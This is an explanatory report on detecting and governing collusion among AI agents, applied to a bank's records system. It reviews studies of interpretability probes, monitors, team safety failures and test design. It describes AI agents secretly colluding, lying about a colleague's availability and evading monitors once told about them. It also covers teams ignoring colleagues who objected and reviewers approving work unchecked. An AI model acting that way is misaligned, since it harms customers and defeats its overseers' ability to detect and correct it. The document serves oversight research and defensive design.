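These methods come from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, April 2026), which introduced the benchmark NARCBench. In the benchmark's main test, four agents discuss a decision and vote between two options. Each of the 50 scenarios runs once without collusion and once with it. In the collusive runs, two of the agents have private instructions to steer the vote and a private channel hidden from the monitor.

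The probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on this test with all four open-weight models. On a card game designed to defeat text monitors, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00. According to the University of Oxford, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every run as collusive when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

The probes did less well on scenarios with a different structure, such as sabotaged code reviews. On these scenarios, the best method caught only 38 per cent of collusive runs when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. AUROC can be fairly high even when detection is this poor, because it averages over all thresholds and an overseer has to choose one.

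### What the probes had detected

In NARCBench, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction without detecting whether the agent had decided to collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Its committees had three to eight members, and anywhere from one member to all but one could collude.

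The NARCBench probe did not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But a refuser's prompt also contained a sentence stating that it had declined, and the probe could have been detecting that sentence. So they removed the instruction, that sentence and the private messages, then had the model process the agents' public replies again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Similar tests on a code-review task and with two other models gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80. The instruction accounted for most of the signal, though part of the drop may have occurred because the shortened text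 was unlike anything in the probe's training data.

The new probe also flagged 59 per cent of the episodes in which the colluders had the instruction but never acted on it.

Mohsin and Rahman call this pitfall "instruction presence" and identify two others. "Outcome leakage" arises because NARCBench scores each committee after its vote. Successful colluders have by definition voted for their chosen option, so a rule that flags any group with such a vote reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without examining a model. Before the vote, the rule detects nothing, and the AUROC of language models that read the transcripts falls from 0.97 to 0.67. A fair test scores every attempt before the outcome, including attempts that fail.

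The "public-record ceiling" is the most collusion that any reader of the agents' public messages could detect. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best reader they could of the agents' public positions, and it caught 5 per cent of attempts, with false alarms on 1 per cent of other episodes. The new probe caught 86 per cent. Most of that gap arose because the public messages contained little evidence, while the probe used activations that the private instruction had shaped. Researchers should measure the ceiling before crediting a probe with beating text monitors.

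### The weaker signal of a decision

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. With the instruction removed, this "decision probe" distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations seem to contain some trace of the decision.

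The monitor is not yet reliable enough to use as an alarm. With the instruction left in place, the best version caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and more training examples did not help. The worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, as the Privacy and Fraud agents do when they arrange the weekly batch.

Probes can also respond to a goal that no prompt contains. Mohsin and Rahman trained a model on colluders' replies until it pursued the colluders' goal without instruction. The probe trained on instructed agents separated these colluders from honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its usual threshold it also flagged 21 to 28 per cent of honest groups. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that probes mostly detect a collusive goal the agent has not refused, wherever that goal came from, although the training may have left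 some other trace in the model.

This makes a probe most useful when the overseer cannot see the goal, such as when an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input. The bank can already read the instructions it gives Privacy and Fraud. It is more worried about a deal they reach by themselves, and detection results for that case are poor. In a test by Rose and colleagues where nobody told agents to approve work they could not verify, the five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. Agents stated the collusion in their explanations in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds, and it is unclear whether the others were deliberate or just bad judgement. On a related set of episodes in which agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-based classifier reached 0.89. An overseer with access to activations should therefore keep reading the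 messages too.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, try to detect collusion without labelled examples by looking for pairs of agents whose activations share concepts absent from the other agents' activations. This might help with deals nobody has anticipated, but the method would not suit the bank because it assumes that the agents share a model and a role. The bank uses more than one model and has separated its agents' roles. The method scored 0.921 on NARCBench's committees, compared with 0.993 for trained probes, but only 0.519 on scenarios that gave agents different roles. The committee result also compares agents told to collude with agents that were not, which leaves the same doubt about what the method detected.

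### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is collusive, and the monitor catches 45 per cent of collusive episodes with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. In 100,000 episodes:

- 100 are collusive, and the monitor catches 45 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

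Of the 1,044 alarms, 45 are real, or about 4 per cent. In general, if π is the share of episodes that are collusive, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1−π)f)

The table applies this to three results from Mohsin and Rahman, keeping π at 1 in 1,000.

| Probe and threshold | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed | Alarms that are real |
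|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision probe, 1% false alarms | 45 | 999 | 55 | 4% |
| Decision probe, 0.1% false alarms | 24 | 100 | 76 | 19% |
| Instruction-trained probe, 1% false alarms | 86 | 999 | 14 | 8% |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct but misses more collusion. Nearly doubling the detection rate improves the reliability of alarms less, because false alarms come from honest episodes, which far outnumber collusive ones.

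The false-alarm rate may also be higher in use than in testing. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between their committee and code-review tasks, a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms gave 2.5 per cent in one direction and 4 per cent in the other. The bank can reset the threshold using its own honest traffic, without examples of collusion.

Evidence from repeated exchanges can help a monitor detect collusion, but if it tests the same honest pair every day at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it will eventually flag them by chance. Rose and colleagues describe a statistical method for limiting this risk. The monitor starts a running total at 1 and, after each exchange, multiplies it by how much more likely that exchange would be under collusion than under honest work. If it raises an alarm only when the total reaches 1/α, the chance that it ever falsely accuses an honest pair is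 at most α. With α = 0.01, the threshold is 100, so five exchanges that are each three times as likely under collusion would raise an alarm (3⁵ = 243), but four would not (3⁴ = 81). The guarantee holds only if the bank knows how honest agents behave, and Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method at scale.

### What the records officer should do with an alarm

With 200 exchanges a week between Privacy and Fraud, and the rates in the worked example, the bank would have about two false alarms a week and one real alarm every 11 weeks. The officer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and penalise nobody on the strength of it. Idowu and colleagues recommend responses that grow with the evidence, from closer scrutiny to an audit and then to sanctions. At the bank, the steps could be:

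1. Software saves the relevant logs and pauses any early deletions involved. The pause ends before a record reaches its seven-year limit.
2. The officer checks whether the departments have approved a settlement that explains the pattern, or whether the policy or the mix of accounts has changed.
3. If neither explains it, the officer reads both agents' messages and compares their decisions with the baseline.
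4. If this separate evidence also points to an unapproved deal, the officer applies the penalty already set for one.

The separate evidence greatly raises the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the officer's investigation confirms 80 per cent of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones. Of the original 1,044 alarms, 36 real ones and about 50 false ones remain, so roughly 42 per cent are now real. That justifies closing the bargaining channel for a month, but not accusing a department of wrongdoing. The calculation assumes that the investigation does not repeat the monitor's mistakes. A second probe on the same activations probably would repeat them, and a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their errors.

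The officer should also audit a random sample of weeks without an alarm, because the monitor in the example misses 55 of every 100 collusive episodes. Random audits make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. They also give the bank an estimate of how common collusion is, which it needs to judge how far to trust an alarm.

The bank should not train its agents to avoid alarms. Anderson warns that if a harmful behaviour still earns a reward, adding a model to penalise it may teach agents to hide it better. Agents can also try to evade a monitor without such training. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitor and instructed the colluders to get past it, the monitor caught 55 per cent of attempts, down from 87 per cent. Resetting the threshold reversed much of that drop.

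For this bank, a screen on the merged request log is the best place to start. It works with closed models and with agents in different roles, and it can detect an understanding that the agents never put into words. The officer can then read the messages to investigate what the screen flags. If the bank later runs open-weight models, it can add a probe for goals that an attacker or faulty training has introduced.

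## Assigning responsibility and settling deadlocks

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to act on it, and dividing the work can leave nobody with that duty. In the quota deal, Reviewer and Operator both did their jobs correctly, but neither was responsible for making sure every customer got a decision.

This is an example of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to ignore a problem that each would have dealt with alone. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. Separation of duties may encourage it. If Privacy, Reviewer and Fraud must all take part in a deletion, each can rely on the other two to catch a mistake.

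The bank also has the opposite problem when Privacy and Fraud each pursue their own goal and neither gives way. It therefore needs rules for ending a deadlock and someone responsible for the whole result.

### A team that promoted what it meant to suppress

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. On one team, an agent wrote documentation that set a target of keeping misinformation below 20 per cent, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. Neither agent saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent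 for a single agent.

The study had 12 tasks, two in software and ten in business consulting. The consulting tasks were modelled on cases in which American agencies had taken action against companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more of the consulting requests, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the difference in ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

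The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split the work into narrow tasks and left out the ethical limits, so agents working on financial projections or web searches did not consider them. Other agents ignored colleagues who objected, then stopped emailing them. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work.

With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap nearly closed on the consulting tasks and on a medical task, but stayed the same size on the news task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 Mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format.

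### One manager and eight coders

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. All four researchers had worked on the earlier study, so their results extend it but do not independently confirm it.

Their main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis.

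No program could meet both targets. If it treats n of the 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is:

[4,000n + 500(100 − n)] / 100 = 500 + 35n

Catching 95 per cent of cases means treating at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis. Even a program that treated nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. A budget of $1,000 pays for treating only 14 people, so a program within that budget would miss at least half the cases. The agents could not meet both targets and had to choose how far to miss each one.

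Each team had one manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared files but could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and used the percentage of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

With Mythos Preview, teams scored about 59 points lower than a single agent. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1, which are less capable. On a version of the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models fell by 12 to 17. A team's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to its results on another.

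### How much diffusion of responsibility explains

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcript of each run and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was failing patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams than with a single agent.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference particular behaviours explain. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 3.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

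That figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The researchers chose how each team was organised, but they only observed whether its agents tested or fixed anything. A more cautious team, for example, might both run more tests and treat more patients. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

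On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, a result that fell just short of statistical significance. Diffusion of responsibility is a convincing explanation for the sepsis results, but the gap in the news teams probably had another cause.

### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the sepsis teams. In one, the manager appointed a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program before dividing the work. The table shows how many points each change added to the team's safety score and, for comparison, the gain from using a single agent.

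| Change | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 59 | 36 | 35 | 1 | 5 |
| Group chat | 54 | 16 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety specification | 54 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Safety lead | 79 | 23 | 38 | 16 | −1 |
| Lead and specification | 84 | 29 | 36 | 19 | 11 |

The lead and the specification together were the most reliable remedy, though they seem to work in different ways. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 76 per cent of the lead's benefit but only 6 per cent of the specification's. The specification probably made coders more cautious within their own modules.

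Review by extra agents, the coders themselves or the manager did not reliably close the gap. Asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program didn't change this, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

A higher safety score does not always mean a better program, since a program that treated everybody would catch every case but cost $4,000 per patient. With Mythos Preview, teams that had both a lead and a specification scored 25 points higher than the single agent, probably because they spent more on treatment. The lead gave priority to one of the two goals instead of reconciling them.

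The same combination did best on the other tasks, though less decisively. In the news task, it recovered about two thirds of the average gap, while a lead alone recovered little. The news task's targets were even less realistic. The 50 most viewed articles had a total of 4.3 million views, short of the required 5 million. Only 45 of the 90 available articles were genuine, so any list of 50 was at least 10 per cent misinformation, twice the permitted share.

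In the consulting tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command and gave it authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this alone raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a written specification raised it further. Most of the other models started with a smaller gap between the team's score and a single agent's.

### Why opposed agents may respond differently

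Every agent in these teams worked towards the same overall result, and each team ran on one Claude model. A coder had no reason to undo a lead's correction to its file, but the Fraud agent would have a reason to resist a correction that let Privacy delete more records. Nobody has shown that a safety lead works among agents with opposed goals or from different model families.

The bank would also have to decide what "safety" means. In the sepsis task, it plainly meant not missing patients. At the bank, the privacy department thinks keeping a record is dangerous, while the fraud department thinks deleting it is. Making either department's agent the lead would settle the dispute in that department's favor.

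The lead should instead answer for results that both departments already accept:

- No record leaves the archive in breach of the written policy.
- No record stays there past its seventh year.
- Every customer who asks for erasure gets a decision on time.

The bank can put these in a short specification and give it to every agent.

### What a safety lead should be allowed to do

A lead who can change anything undoes the separation of duties, because the lead can then produce any outcome alone. The bank could give the lead a weaker power, such as stopping work or referring a problem to someone senior. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead limited in either way, but some of their other arrangements come close.

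| Lead's power | Closest test | Effect at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Edit anything | One coder answered for the whole program and could change any file. This often worked. | The lead could delete a record alone. |
| Stop work | Reviewers could withhold approval. This was unreliable. | The lead could not delete a record alone, but could keep one illegally. |
| Refer upward | Coders had to report concerns to the manager. This was unreliable. | The lead could do neither alone, but a referral achieves nothing if nobody answers it. |

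This seems to favour a lead with the power to edit, but having one agent answerable for the whole result may matter more. Srinivasan and colleagues made every coder responsible for safety and told them all to fix any safety problem, whichever module it came from. The gap remained, so the power to edit was not enough. The bank can make one agent answerable for the whole result without letting the lead edit everything.

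Another difference is that a software team can usually undo a wrong edit by restoring an earlier version of the file, whereas the bank cannot restore a deleted record.

The bank could add a fifth agent, Lead, with limited powers. Lead may pause an early deletion but must refer every pause to the records officer, and the pause expires after five working days unless the officer extends it. Lead may also propose a correction to a request, but any change cancels existing approvals, so the corrected request has to go through Reviewer and Fraud again. This lets Lead correct mistakes without being able to carry out its own changes.

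Lead should also be responsible for looking for problems, since the sepsis teams often didn't test the finished program. Each week it should compare the customers' letters with the decisions made and list every record close to its seven-year limit.

A person must still answer for Lead's work. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an AI agent, and recommend a named human owner for each agent. At the bank, the records officer should answer to the board for Lead and for the results in the specification.

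### Five rules for ending a deadlock

A lead can notice that Privacy and Fraud are deadlocked, but has no authority to decide between them. The bank can choose from five kinds of rule for settling such deadlocks, and most systems will need more than one.

| Rule | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Until somebody decides, the system takes the course that is easiest to reverse. | The agent that the default favours can win by stalling. |
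| Time limit | The dispute moves to another stage after a fixed period. | The limit is useless unless something follows it. |
| Referral to a named person | That person decides the case. | The person may be absent or overloaded. |
| Arbitrator | An outsider whom both sides accepted in advance decides. | Arbitration is slow and expensive. |
| Separate domains | Each agent decides alone about its own group of records. | Neither agent checks the other within its domain. |

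Giving each agent its own domain ends deadlocks with the least overhead, but it removes the separation of duties. If Privacy could decide alone about small accounts, it could delete any of those records without involving a second agent.

A default also affects bargaining. If the bank keeps every disputed record, Fraud has little reason to compromise, because the records are kept for as long as the dispute lasts. The default therefore needs a time limit, and it should have some disadvantage for the favoured side too.

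### A record that Privacy wants deleted and Fraud wants kept

Suppose a customer closed an account on 1 March 2021, so the law permits deletion from 1 March 2026 and requires it on 1 March 2028. The account has an old fraud alert, and in April 2026 the customer asks the bank to erase the record. The records officer cannot overrule the departments, so the board first has to authorise the officer to decide individual cases, and both departments have to accept this. The case could then proceed as follows:

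1. Software files the request. Reviewer approves it, but Fraud refuses consent.
2. The safe default applies, so the record stays in the archive. Software locks it, and nobody in either department can open it without the officer's permission. This reduces the risk of a leak and makes delay less attractive to Fraud.
3. Privacy and Fraud have five working days to propose a settlement. It takes effect only if both departments approve it.
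4. If they do not settle, the case goes to the officer with a one-page argument from each side. The officer has ten working days. The officer can decide alone to keep the record, but needs a second person's agreement to delete it.
5. If the officer misses the deadline, a named deputy takes over with the same limit. If the deputy misses it too, the record stays locked and software reports the delay to the board.
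6. On 1 March 2028 the default reverses. Operator's program deletes the record without a request or anyone's consent, after warning the officer 30 days earlier.

The last step removes the vetoes, including Reviewer's and Privacy's, that could lead the bank to keep a record illegally. But it also lets anyone who can change the closing date trigger an early deletion, so the bank should require two people to approve any change to that date.

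If similar cases keep arriving, the officer should collect them and ask the board for a general rule.

### How many cases one officer can decide

Suppose the officer works 35 hours a week and spends 20 of them on alarms, audits and the agents' agreements. That leaves 15 hours for referrals, enough to decide 45 a week if each takes 20 minutes.

In the earlier bank example, Privacy made 1,000 requests for early deletion in a month and Fraud refused 400. If every refusal went to the officer, about 92 would arrive each week, twice as many as one person could decide. The bank should therefore refer only cases that no approved settlement covers. If one refusal in ten is such a case, the officer would receive about nine a week and spend three hours in total deciding them.

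The officer needs some spare capacity, because referrals will not arrive evenly. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from referral to decision, in weeks:

1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases the officer can decide in a week and λ is the average number that arrive. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take much longer than others, and that the officer takes them in order. With μ = 45 and a five-day week, it gives these results:

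| Referrals a week | Officer's time | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 hours | Under a quarter of a day |
| 40 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 1 day |
| 44 | 14 hours 40 minutes | 5 days |
| 60 | 20 hours, 5 more than available | Keeps growing |

Four extra cases a week barely affect the wait when the officer has a light caseload, but near the officer's limit they increase it from one day to five. At 60 referrals a week, the backlog grows by 15 cases each week.

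Fraud could exploit this by refusing more requests, since an overloaded officer leaves more records in the archive. The bank can limit this by requiring a person in the fraud department to sign each refusal above an agreed weekly number.

An officer under pressure may also keep up by reading less. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when cases exceed it. They also suggest adding cases with known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. If the average time per decision falls from 20 minutes to five, the bank should check the quality of the decisions before treating a smaller backlog as an improvement.

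### One owner, several owners or no common authority

The choice of these rules depends on how much authority the agents' owners share, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. Their framework lists possible controls and who could apply them, but does not test which work best.

| Situation | Who sets the rules | How a deadlock can end |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation owns every agent | The owner | The owner names someone to decide |
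| Several organisations share a framework | The members together, or a platform they have joined | An arbitrator decides under an agreement made beforehand |
| No common authority | Each owner, for its own agents only | Either side withdraws |

When a system has one owner, the main duty is to name who answers for each agent and who may stop it. The bank is a single owner, but Reid and colleagues also allow a division or team to count as an "organisation" if it has its own authority. Since the bank's departments want different things, the bank should borrow some of the rules meant for separate firms, such as a written agreement on how to settle disputes.

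When several organisations cooperate, none of them can appoint a lead with power over everyone's agents. Each is responsible for its own agents, and their agreement has to cover everything else. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement name the arbitrators, specify what evidence will count and set a period in which either side can cancel an important commitment. If Alder hosted the archive, for example, its contract could require it to wait 48 hours before carrying out the bank's order to delete a record. Without that wait, an arbitrator might rule in the bank's favour after the record had been deleted.

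When agents have no common authority, neither side can force the other to accept an arbitrator. An owner can only control its own agents, treat the others as untrusted and limit what it could lose. The bank could end up in this position without planning to, because a customer may send an AI agent to ask for erasure. The bank has no power over that agent and may not know that the request came from an AI. It should therefore confirm the request directly with the customer before filing it.

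## Testing the design

The bank's safeguards can each work as intended and still fail together. For example, Lead's pauses, Fraud's refusals and the monitor's alarms all send cases to the same officer, who might cope with any one but not all three in one week. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the agents together, in the arrangement the organisation plans to use. Such failures often take many rounds to develop, so short tests can miss them.

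### The order of the tests

1. Write down the intended outcome, the measures and the results that would stop deployment.
2. Build a closed copy of the system. Start with few agents and few permitted actions, and add the rest in stages.
3. Plant failures that the tests ought to find, to confirm that they can find them.
4. Compare the full design with simpler versions on the same cases.
5. Run the full design many times under ordinary conditions.
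6. Break parts of it on purpose, for example by delaying a reply, removing an agent or returning two contradictory records.
7. Repeat the tests after any change of model, instructions, tools or number of agents.

The bank's intended outcome is the short specification that both departments accepted. The bank should decide how to measure that outcome before the first run, because testers who have already seen the results can usually find a measure that makes the results look good.

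| Measure | What the bank counts |
|---|---|
| Task success | Old cases with known outcomes that the system decides correctly and on time |
| Harm | Records deleted in breach of the policy or kept past the seventh year |
| Collusion | Unapproved deals, and what customers lose by them |
| Conflict | Duplicate requests, repeated holds and other obstruction |
| Deadlocks | Cases that reach the officer, and the time to a decision |
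| Cost | Model use, the officer's hours and proper deletions wrongly refused |

The bank should count collusion per opportunity and test with as many agents as it will deploy. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of one model a quiz in which each copy held only some of the answers. The rules banned sharing, but every copy could write to a wiki, whose pages the others could open only by guessing the exact title. Averaged over five models, copies took a missing answer from the wiki in 17 per cent of opportunities with two copies and 56 per cent with 128. The share of games with at least one such use reached 99 per cent with only 16 copies, because bigger games offer more opportunities, so measuring by game would have hidden most of the increase in the rate per opportunity.

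### Which versions to compare

| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| One agent with both duties | Whether dividing the work helps at all |
| The same team with no restrictions | What the safeguards achieve together |
| Full design without limits on channels | What the limits add |
| Full design without Reviewer | What independent approval adds |
| Full design without the monitor and penalties | What detection adds |
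| Full design without Lead | What a single answerable agent adds |

The single agent belongs in the table because teams in several earlier studies did worse than one agent on the same model.

Testing safeguards by removing one at a time can make a useful one look useless. At the bank, software files every erasure request directly, and Lead also compares customers' letters with the decisions. If the bank removes either safeguard, the other still exposes a withheld request. The quota deal becomes possible again only when both are gone, so the bank should also test the system with both removed.

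Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, built software for such comparisons. It changes one factor at a time and pairs each run under attack with an attack-free run of the same system. In one test, agents repaired faults in shared software while one compromised agent or a colluding pair tried to do harm.

| Safeguard | One compromised agent succeeded | Colluding pair succeeded |
|---|---|---|
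| None | 72% | 30% |
| Warning in the instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model that summarises untrusted material | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian worked well against one bad agent but did not measurably help against two, probably because each colluder's actions looked harmless on their own. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. A bank that tested its monitor only against a single rogue agent would learn little about how well it handles collusion.

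In runs without an attack, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 per cent of ordinary tasks, but the agents tried again and finished about as many tasks as before. The summarising model reduced the share of faults repaired in these runs by 9.2 percentage points.

### Regret and coalition advantage

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by its effect on tasks whose best possible result can be calculated. The agents schedule hospital patients, divide up software jobs or arrange meetings. They exchange messages for several rounds and then choose their actions. Each agent earns a known reward, and the intended objective is the sum of these rewards.

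Overall regret measures how far the group fell short of its best possible result, on a scale from 0 to 1:

(F_best − F_actual) / (F_best − F_worst)

An agent's own regret, δᵢ, is the best reward it could have earned, given what the others did, minus the reward it received. Coalition advantage compares the two groups:

average δᵢ outside the coalition − average δᵢ inside it

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, each choose one batch of records from a list of six. A and B collude and persuade C and D that the two best remaining batches are already taken.

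| Agent | Reward received | Best available reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The group earned 29. If the best possible total was 36 and the worst was 1, overall regret is 7/35, or 0.2. The coalition's average regret is 0.5 and the outsiders' is 3.5, so the coalition advantage is 3.

Two agents can have a positive advantage because they chose well, without colluding. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare the pair's advantage with what the same two agents get in a run without the suspected cause.

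These measures need an objective that everyone accepts, which Privacy and Fraud lack. In the quota deal, both agents also belong to the coalition, and customers bear the loss. The bank should therefore calculate regret for the customers, such as the number of days each one waited beyond the date promised in the policy. The 51st customer's delay would then count as a loss even though both departments were satisfied.

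### A private channel for two ordinary agents

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents collude when nobody suggests it. They chose two agents at random and gave them a private channel, with no hint about how to use it. The task and instructions otherwise matched a control in which all agents shared one public channel. They tested 19 models on ten scenarios each, running each scenario twice. In a second version, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

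Coalition advantage rose above the control in 11 of the 19 models without prompting and in 15 with it. The first result is close to what chance would give. If the channel had no effect, each model would be about as likely to show a rise as a fall, and the probability of at least 11 rises would be:

[C(19,11) + C(19,12) + … + C(19,19)] / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.32

C(19,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 19 models. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.01 for at least 15 rises, so the prompted result is much harder to attribute to chance.

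The paper's own significance tests, which also use the size of each change, support the same conclusion for the unprompted agents. A language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Measure | Average change with a private channel | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 | 0.25 |
| Collusion score for messages | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 | 0.00002 |

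Here p is the probability of a rise at least this large if the channel had no effect. The channel clearly changed what the agents wrote, but there is no reliable evidence that it changed who gained.

Even the change in the messages may be partly harmless. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a job that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, which a manager might welcome. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

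They then ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 scenarios, and its advantage rose by 2.18 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 4.30). This estimate is probably too high, because they picked the model after its gain looked large with ten scenarios and then extended that evaluation instead of starting a new one. The result is a reason to test GPT-4.1 mini again, but it is not evidence about models in general.

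### Planning to collude and doing it

Agents that planned to collude often failed to do so. Models whose messages scored higher for collusion did not tend to have a higher coalition advantage, whether or not the researchers had prompted the agents. With 19 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but neither measure can safely replace the other.

Agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct agreed to collude but gained little. To check whether this was because others had already taken the best jobs, Nakamura and colleagues let the colluders choose first, but the colluders still passed up better options. They apparently lacked the skill to carry out their plan. This offers little reassurance to a bank that expects to upgrade its models, because more capable agents might succeed.

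Hagag and colleagues reused the software-jobs task and found no measurable gain for colluding agents with any model or arrangement they tried. Without safeguards, the colluders did slightly worse than the other agents. Because there was no gain for a safeguard to reduce, a test in this setting cannot show whether one works. The bank's tests need to include cases in which Privacy and Fraud would both benefit from a deal.

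### The agent that controls shared resources

A coalition's membership can matter more than its goal. In the hospital task, most agents ran one department each, while a "provisioner" moved supplies between hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to help themselves without harming the overall result. Coalitions that included the provisioner kept their own regret between 0.02 and 0.08, and overall regret stayed as low as in honest runs. Coalitions of departments alone had regret of 0.20 to 0.32 because they had fewer useful actions.

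The provisioner's coalition did well for itself while the hospitals as a whole seemed to run normally, so a test that tracked only overall performance would have missed the coalition. This result comes from only five scenarios per arrangement.

At the bank, Reviewer's position is the most comparable, because both departments' agents need its approval. The test plan should include coalitions of Reviewer with Privacy and of Reviewer with Fraud, even though Reviewer has no goal of its own.

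### Two countermeasures

Nakamura and colleagues also tested two ways of reducing collusion. In the first, a model read the private channel and posted any coordination it found on the public board. The agents were told to collude, and each of 40 scenarios ran with and without the audit. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, a reduction of 3.38 (95 per cent interval 0.71 to 6.06). The audit probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The auditor was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which job. Honest agents make such agreements too, so the bank should measure false alarms before copying the audit.

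The other countermeasure addressed lies by colluding agents, which repeatedly claimed that a colleague was unavailable for meetings. When every agent could see a tamper-proof record of that colleague's true availability, agents accepted the lie in no cases, down from 8 of 40, although the liars sent about as many false messages as before. This supports the bank's plan to have its programs read dates from the register instead of from an agent's request.

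### How many runs the bank needs

A test that finds no collusion shows only that collusion is probably rarer than some limit. If it occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests. The last column below assumes that each of the bank's runs simulates one month.

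| Runs with no collusion | Highest compatible rate | Collusion could still occur about every |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 months |
| 59 | 5% | 20 months |
| 299 | 1% | 8 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 83 years |

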